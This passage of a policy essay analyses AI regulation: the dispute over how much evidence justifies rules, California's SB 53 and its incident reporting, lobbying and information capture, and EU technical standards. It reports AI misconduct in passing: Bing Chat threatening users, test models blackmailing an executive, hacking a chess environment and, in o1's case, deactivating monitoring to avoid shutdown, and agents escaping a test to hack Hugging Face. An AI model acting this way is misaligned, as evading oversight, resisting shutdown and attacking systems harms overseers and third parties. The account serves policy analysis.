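Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that evidence is indispensable, but that the available evidence about AI is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong with Bing Chat, a chatbot it released in February 2023 that sometimes threatened its users. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. They can easily test whether a model makes openly racist statements, but subtler racist associations are harder to detect and can persist after a developer trains away the open racism.

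Past evidence is also a poor guide to a disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the same arithmetic as for clean test runs, nine consecutive successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent.

These biases are real, but Casper and colleagues mostly list ones that hide harm. Others exaggerate it. Researchers design test scenarios to provoke misconduct, and a model that blackmails an executive gets far more publicity than one that behaves well.

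Opponents of waiting for more evidence draw their main historical argument from tobacco and fossil fuels, industries that used calls for more research to delay regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of both. By 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found a 52 per cent higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research, but publicly emphasised uncertainty and supported organisations that would call for more studies. The first regulation, in 1966, required only a warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative.

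S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". To illustrate this, Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess who said what. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from the letter opposing SB 1047. The quotations do sound alike, but a request for more evidence can be a stalling tactic in one debate and reasonable in another.

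The comparison supports disclosure rules better than it supports restrictions on AI. Tobacco companies had evidence of harm in their own files, so forcing them to publish it would have changed the debate. In 2024 nobody had data on AI catastrophes comparable to the data on smokers' death rates. The cases are also hand-picked, because people remember the industries that demanded proof and turned out to be wrong. To find out how much suspicion such a demand deserves, historians would have to collect many cases and count how often the industry was right. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives.

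### Undisclosed company ties

Casper and colleagues also accused five of *A Path*'s 17 authors of failing to disclose ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and others had co-founded firms such as Databricks, Together AI and World Labs. The paper listed only their academic affiliations. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the piece reflected their personal views, but they didn't name the companies. When all 17 published on the subject again in July 2025, they listed company roles.

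The complaint was fair. A legislator who reads a call for caution should know that nearly a third of its authors work for or helped found companies that might benefit from it. But those ties don't refute their argument, and at least one of the 17 has since supported much stronger rules. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, was among the experts who advised on the mandatory safety standards that California's government recommended in November 2026, according to the Governor of California.

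### Rules that produce information

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which restricts what developers may do, from process regulation, which makes them produce information. They argue that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is also a reason to pass process rules, because without them the evidence may never appear.

They propose 15 goals of this kind. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, to pay for independent risk assessments, and to monitor how people use a model after its release. Governments could also require developers to report serious incidents and document how they would shut a model down. The law could protect employees who report violations and let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors.

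Much of this depends on paperwork. Lawyers often advise companies not to write dangers down, because an engineer's email about a design fault can make them lose a lawsuit. A law that requires written risk assessments forces companies to create such records, and a company that records a danger and does nothing will have trouble defending itself in court. A company can still avoid looking hard for dangers, so internal assessments work best alongside independent ones.

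Casper and colleagues scored seven jurisdictions on the 15 goals as of February 2025.

| Jurisdiction | Fully in place | Partly in place | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

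The only goal in place in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom was a government AI institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents. The scores measure which rules exist, not how well they work, and they give a label on AI-generated pictures the same weight as an independent risk assessment. The American row covers only federal policy, so it would not reflect the reporting and whistleblower rules California has since adopted.

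### A rule that costs 10

Suppose a rule costs 10 and halves the chance of a harm of 500. If the chance of the harm is p, the rule prevents an expected loss of

0.5 × p × 500 = 250p

so it pays for itself if p is above 4 per cent. At 5 per cent, it prevents an expected loss of 12.5, a net gain of 2.5. At 3 per cent, it prevents only 7.5, a net loss of 2.5.

Suppose the legislature thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 3 per cent or 5 per cent. The rule then breaks even on average, so the legislature has no reason to prefer either vote. If a reporting duty first revealed the true figure, the legislature would pass the rule only at 5 per cent. It would gain 2.5 half the time, or 1.25 on average, so the duty is worth imposing if it costs less than 1.25.

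Real reports are less conclusive. Suppose they point to the correct figure 80 per cent of the time. A report that points to 5 per cent then raises the average estimate to 4.6 per cent, and at that level the rule gains 1.5. Half of reports point to 5 per cent, so the reports are worth 0.75. A reporting duty is still worthwhile if it costs 0.5, but not if it costs 1. If everyone already agreed that the chance was between 1 and 3 per cent, the reports would be worth nothing for this decision, because they couldn't change the vote.

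The harm may also occur while the legislature waits for the reports. If repealing the rule would immediately end its costs, the legislature would do just as well in this example to pass the rule now and repeal it if the reports pointed to 3 per cent. Waiting is better if repeal is unlikely or most of the cost comes at the start. The demand for a high standard of proof is therefore most persuasive for rules that are expensive to set up and have no end date. Legislators can partly meet that demand by making a rule expire unless they renew it.

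For the largest harms, nobody knows the probability this calculation requires. If the harm is 50,000 instead of 500, the rule is worthwhile at any chance above 0.04 per cent. Casper and colleagues quote Narayanan and Kapoor, who think it isn't meaningful to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimates. They may be right, but a legislator who votes against the rule is still acting as if the chance were below 0.04 per cent. Supporters can easily make the opposite mistake, since almost any rule looks worthwhile if they imagine a large enough harm.

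### The California Report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help the state develop a better approach. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, had co-written *A Path* with 16 others. The group's final report, published in June 2025, moved somewhat towards Casper and colleagues' position on evidence.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues count simulations, forecasts and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. This example makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is. Physicists can predict an explosion from a well-tested theory, but AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a new model will do.

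Their history of the internet is more persuasive, because it shows that the effects of delay can be as hard to undo as a bad law. By 1976 researchers were warning that the design of most operating systems made security very difficult. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the computers on the internet, but it spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. Policymakers still went on responding to individual incidents, and by the time the internet was a commercial network, its security flaws were too deeply embedded to remove.

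The group took the "evidence dilemma" from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, for which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led 96 experts. The dilemma is the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The group responded with "trust but verify", in which companies disclose what they know about their models and independent assessors check what they disclose.

Three weeks later Wiener expanded SB 53 to require transparency from the largest AI companies, based on the group's recommendations (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). According to the California State Assembly, the bill required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risk, but set no particular standards for managing it. It defined catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California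 AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments weakened one of the bill's ways of getting evidence by narrowing the group of employees protected as whistleblowers.

### What the first year revealed

In 2025 the International AI Safety Report listed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the risks for which evidence was unclear but growing. The evidence became much clearer in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that hypothetical risks have become "serious, documented concerns", and mention models that exploited previously unknown software flaws.

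Laboratory tests had given some warning. The California Report described models that tried to hack their environment to win at chess. It also described a test in which researchers led OpenAI's o1 to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal. The model tried to deactivate the monitoring in 5 per cent of cases. Legislators therefore had more than a year's notice of roughly the kind of trouble that followed, although they couldn't have known which of many alarming test results would matter.

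The public has learned very little from SB 53's incident reports so far. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The state won't publish its first anonymised summary until 2027, and a provision reproduced by Sidley exempts the reports themselves from public-records requests.

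The narrow definition of an incident is a bigger problem. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that loss of control counts only if someone is hurt, and theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. A law meant to produce early evidence therefore mostly requires reports only after harm has occurred. Aviation authorities also collect reports of near misses, which are much more common than crashes and can reveal the same faults.

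California also got information about the Hugging Face attack through an investigation by its attorney general, who subpoenaed OpenAI in October for details of its models' security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company. He claims that OpenAI's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), which a court has yet to decide. The European Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic likewise followed disclosures by the companies.

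The incident changed some minds about how much regulation is justified. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November California's governor, citing dozens of recent escapes from test environments, proposed wider incident reporting and verified plans for containing and shutting down dangerous models.

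Newsom's supporters could argue that waiting worked, because these proposals address failures that have occurred. Wiener told Pho that the governor should have accepted the original bill. California had no catastrophe in the two years after the veto, but that is weak evidence that the risk was low, just as Challenger's nine flights before the disaster were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

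The November proposals also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The state can't wait for much direct evidence before using it, because by the time a model can design its own successor without human input, it may be too late to impose a limit. A blueprint of the kind proposed in 2024 would help. The legislature could require developers to report how much of their AI research runs without human direction, and decide in advance what level would trigger the cap.

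## Who supplies the technical picture, and who checks it?

If California wanted to cap AI research that runs without human direction, it would need to know how much of this research takes place, and only the developers have those figures. Developers also hold the weights, training records, usage logs and most of the test results, and they employ many of the people who can interpret this material. A regulator therefore learns about a new model mainly from documents its developer wrote.

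### What developers publish and leave out

SB 53 lets large developers redact trade secrets, and details that could endanger security or public safety, from the safety frameworks and test summaries they publish. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore see where a passage is missing, but they will find it much harder to notice that a developer never ran a test, or ran it and left it out of the summary.

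Outside evaluators can fill some of these gaps, but usually on the developer's terms. METR, for instance, could study Mythos 5.2 only from outside, and Anthropic could edit its summary. Evaluators who want early access to the next model also have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one.

Much of what companies disclose began as a voluntary promise. In 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly done to meet them. According to the study, voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and work across several legal systems, but a promise can also give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. The scores can't fully show whether a company acted, since one that did the work privately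 would score badly.

### Who sends evidence to American agencies?

US federal agencies generally must invite and consider public comments on a proposed rule before adopting it. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies gain control over a decision by submitting more technical material than officials can process.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the file for one proposed rule or request for information. They chose dockets that were clearly about AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments, which the researchers cut to 2,664 by removing attachments shorter than two pages and near-identical comments from mass campaigns, among others. They then used a language model to extract the sources that each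 comment cited. In a check against hand-labelled comments, about a fifth of what the model extracted was wrong, and it missed between a tenth and a fifth of the cited sources.

Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university or civil society comment of the same length cited more than nine. Businesses also relied heavily on websites, citing research articles 83 per cent less often than websites. Extraction errors could distort the comparison between groups if, for example, universities write tidier reference lists that a program reads more easily, but the error rates would have to differ greatly between groups to explain a twofold difference.

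These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with citations, but they don't show that companies have little information. Unpublished tests don't appear in citation counts, whether a company's engineer describes them to an agency or the company withholds them. The "business" category also leaves out trade associations, which often represent the same companies. At equal length, trade associations cited about two-thirds more sources than businesses did, and over three times as many legal sources.

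Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", who broaden a regulator's options, because these groups cited every type of source more often than businesses did. This seems generous, because a campaign group can cite 50 articles, statutes and news reports that all support the same ban. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine how commenters used their sources.

More than half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, an average of 55 each, compared with about two for the other commenters. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Some may comment more often or at greater length, and a laboratory that ran the only study of a problem has to cite itself. Still, an official who reads several comments from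 one of these organisations may be seeing the same few studies each time.

Of the research that businesses cited, 15.6 per cent was their own, compared with 40.3 per cent for universities. This doesn't fit the statement in the paper's discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses did cite their own research, about 64 per cent of it was preprints, which are papers that no journal or conference has yet reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations.

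This evidence doesn't cover private briefings, which leave no citations to count. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, reports that six of the largest technology companies employ more than 350 lobbyists in all, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. Tran and colleagues also couldn't measure whether the comments changed any rule. They cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, and earlier research which found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. The public record can therefore look balanced even if the decisions favor some groups over others.

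### Using technical claims to influence the law

Companies can also influence legislation through how they present their safety work. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) apply the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between using technology to avoid a law and using it to change the law a company expects to face. Training on synthetic data to try to escape consent rules is an example of the first. Yew and Judge put evaluations in the second group.

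AI companies make two arguments about evaluations that reinforce each other. First, they present their tests as rigorous enough to detect when a model needs stronger safeguards, which makes voluntary promises like "if the model can do this, we will do that" look sufficient. Second, they call the science of evaluation "nascent" and treat this as a reason to fund more research and postpone binding rules. Dario Amodei made the second argument in Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, writing that it was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The new research then makes the tests look more rigorous, which strengthens the case for voluntary promises.

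Tests could be good enough for the public to rely on a company's promise but not good enough for a law that enforces the promise, though the two claims seem hard to reconcile. Tests prove danger more easily than safety, so a company could sensibly support a duty to test and still oppose a licence that depends on passing. Yew and Judge acknowledge that the techniques may work and that governments need technical expertise to assess companies' claims.

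SB 53, which took effect after they wrote, made safety frameworks partly enforceable. Their argument still applies, though less strongly, because each developer chooses its own thresholds.

A vendor's choice of words can also mislead officials who don't intend to favour anyone. Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" is a method in which a model judges answers against written principles, and developers use those judgments in training. Yew and Judge note that documents from the European Parliament's archive unit said the method ensures that the AI follows its constitutional rules. Training can make a model more likely to follow rules, but can't ensure that the model will follow them. An official with some technical training, or with a trained colleague to ask, would probably have caught the mistake.

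### Public bodies with their own experts

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress from 1974 until 1995, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. Newt Gingrich closed it after he became Speaker of the House. Moran, writing for a group that scrutinises the executive branch, wants Congress to rebuild the office so that members can learn about a technology from somebody other than the industry. This would help members who don't use AI, as well as those who use it a lot but misunderstand it. An office that took a year over each report would have trouble keeping up with language models, so it would also need to issue short, dated notes.

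An office of advisers can read test results, but testing a model requires computers, engineers and access to the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute can do this work. MLex reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share models with both countries' national testing bodies even though there may be no legal requirement to do so, and describes this as part of companies' attempts to avoid strict rules. A body that depends on companies' cooperation is in a weak position to publish findings they want kept quiet. Yew and Judge quote a 2025 report by the journalist Billy Perrigo that the British institute often didn't disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them. The institute gave security and intellectual property as its reasons. It has since published some awkward findings, including how often Mythos 5.2 considered that it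 might be in a test.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers because it can demand access to a model, but its evaluation unit has only 36 people. The AI Act also sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert can lead the Commission to evaluate the model or bring it under the stricter rules for systemic risk. The panel can't order a company to do anything, so its usefulness depends on whether its members can get good information and whether the Office has enough staff to follow up on its alerts.

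Governments could also let private bodies do more of the checking. Clark and Hadfield proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), while Clark worked at OpenAI. They argued that public rule-making moves much more slowly than AI and that governments have little money to keep up. In a regulatory market, the government sets the goals and licenses private regulators, which compete to supply detailed oversight. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, with its licensed assessors, came fairly close to this.

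Competition could produce better tests, but also more lenient ones. Yew and Judge point out that banks paid the credit rating agencies that rated their bonds, which gave the agencies an incentive to rate them generously. A developer that chooses and pays its own assessor creates the same incentive. A regulator could instead assign the assessors, or retest a sample of the models they pass, but it would need some experts of its own.

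### How a standard turns a description into a duty

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". Engineers can't test for that until someone decides what to measure and on which cases, and technical standards supply these details. Suppose the standard for software that sorts job applicants specified a test on 1,000 past applications, with error rates reported separately for men and women. A provider that followed it would be presumed to comply with the law, while one that used another method would have to show that it complied. Most companies will follow such standards for that reason, although they are formally voluntary.

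Someone also has to decide how large a difference between men and women is acceptable. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* points out that the standards bodies must make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights.

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for these standards. According to Euronews (2025), their members are 34 national standards bodies. Experts appointed by those bodies draft the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work but do not vote or draft. The Commission reviews the finished text and decides whether to give it legal effect.

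Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate the committee. In its reply, the European Commission said it held no official statistics on who takes part. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission said that, according to a 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. This figure is weak reassurance without a response rate, and an independent consultant may have industry clients.

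The European Commission is right that the committee needs people who have built such systems, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. But neither point explains why the public can't find out whom each expert works for. In an earlier letter, the Commission gave data protection and copyright as reasons for not sharing member lists and minutes, and suggested that interested people join through their national standards body. Joining takes time and money, and companies have more of both than charities do. The EU partly compensates by funding four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year to work on standards for everything from toys to AI. One of them, Small Business Standards, leads the working group that drafts the AI standards on risk and quality management.

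The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and that there is an overriding public interest in letting people read them. The Commission argues that the ruling applies only once it publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, so drafts can stay private, although people can comment on them during a public enquiry. On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them, but it should encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

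In the Commission's review in February 2025, about a dozen officials examined all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The Commission also refused to accept an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a substitute for the Act's rules on quality management, because "risk" means something different in each. In management standards, it usually means uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives. The Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights, so a company could manage risks to its own objectives well and still neglect the risks the Act covers.

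### Why the standards were late

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, so the experts began work while the law's text was still changing. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI quality, stresses the size of the task and describes heated arguments among hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part. Some of this delay came from the need for consensus. When the standards bodies tried to speed up the work by cutting stages and giving the most delayed drafts to a smaller group, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

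The delay then led the European Parliament and the Council to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that the late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission had wanted to tie the new start dates to its own confirmation that standards and other compliance tools were available. The Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

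With a flexible start date, companies don't have to comply before they know how. But unless the law also sets a final deadline, companies with staff on the committee can postpone their own obligations by prolonging its work. A fixed date removes that incentive and lets everyone plan, but it may arrive before the standards are ready. The legislators made the better choice in fixing the date, provided that the Commission has a substitute for the standards ready. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is drafting guidelines in case the standards miss the 2027 date. The Commission could also write binding "common specifications", but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to.

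Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the postponement was mostly cosmetic because Europe delayed the deadlines without reducing the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems. Even a reader who doubts that the demands are excessive can accept that the postponement only gave companies more time. In October 2026, one standard had been published, and companies had 14 months until the first postponed deadline.

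### Ways to keep the law current

The United States has put less of this detail into law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST, a federal agency that has long written technical guidelines. Yew and Judge list "measurement science" and guidelines for evaluations among the projects of the Center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. NIST can revise such guidelines without asking Congress, but they are not binding until a statute or a contract refers to them. A court might still treat them as evidence of what a careful company does.

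Legislators who want binding rules that don't go out of date have several options, each with a different cost.

| Method | Cost in certainty | Cost in accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated acts, in which the Commission changes details of a law | A company near a threshold can't rely on it staying put | The Parliament and the Council can block a change but not amend it |
| Review dates | Low between reviews, but an outdated rule can last for years | Low, because legislators vote on any change |
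| A duty to meet the "state of the art" | Companies may not know what it requires until a regulator or court decides | Leading companies help to set the level through their own practice |
| Expert panels | Depends on whether officials must follow the advice | Voters can't remove the experts, who may have ties to industry |

Delegated acts are best for setting numbers and technical lists. Besides changing the AI Act's compute threshold, the Commission can now use them to limit some of the Act's requirements where other EU product law protects people at least as well. It must identify the products and requirements concerned, and it may not reduce protection. These conditions make the power easier to justify, because a court can check whether the Commission met them.

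A new prohibition should go through the legislature, even though this is slower, because officials who could add bans on their own could also ban something that most voters want to keep. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the list of banned practices under review. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council added AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, more than two years after the Act entered into force, and such apps spread widely in the meantime.

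The new prohibition also relies on the state of the art. It covers systems intended to generate such material, as well as those that foreseeably and reproducibly generate it and lack reasonable safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of it. If the leading image services blocked 95 per cent of such requests in a standard test, a small company that blocked 80 per cent would probably fall short, even if 80 per cent had been the best anyone could do a year earlier. If safeguards only had to match the state of the art, the leading companies could lower the legal standard by weakening their own filters.

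The quickest method is for the regulator to publish its reading of the law. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models aren't binding, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that they carry weight because only the Commission enforces the rules for those models. The Commission has used the guidelines to extend "serious incidents" to serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. It can publish or correct such a reading within months. However, no legislator votes on it, and a company that disagrees may have to risk a fine to get a court to rule on the question.
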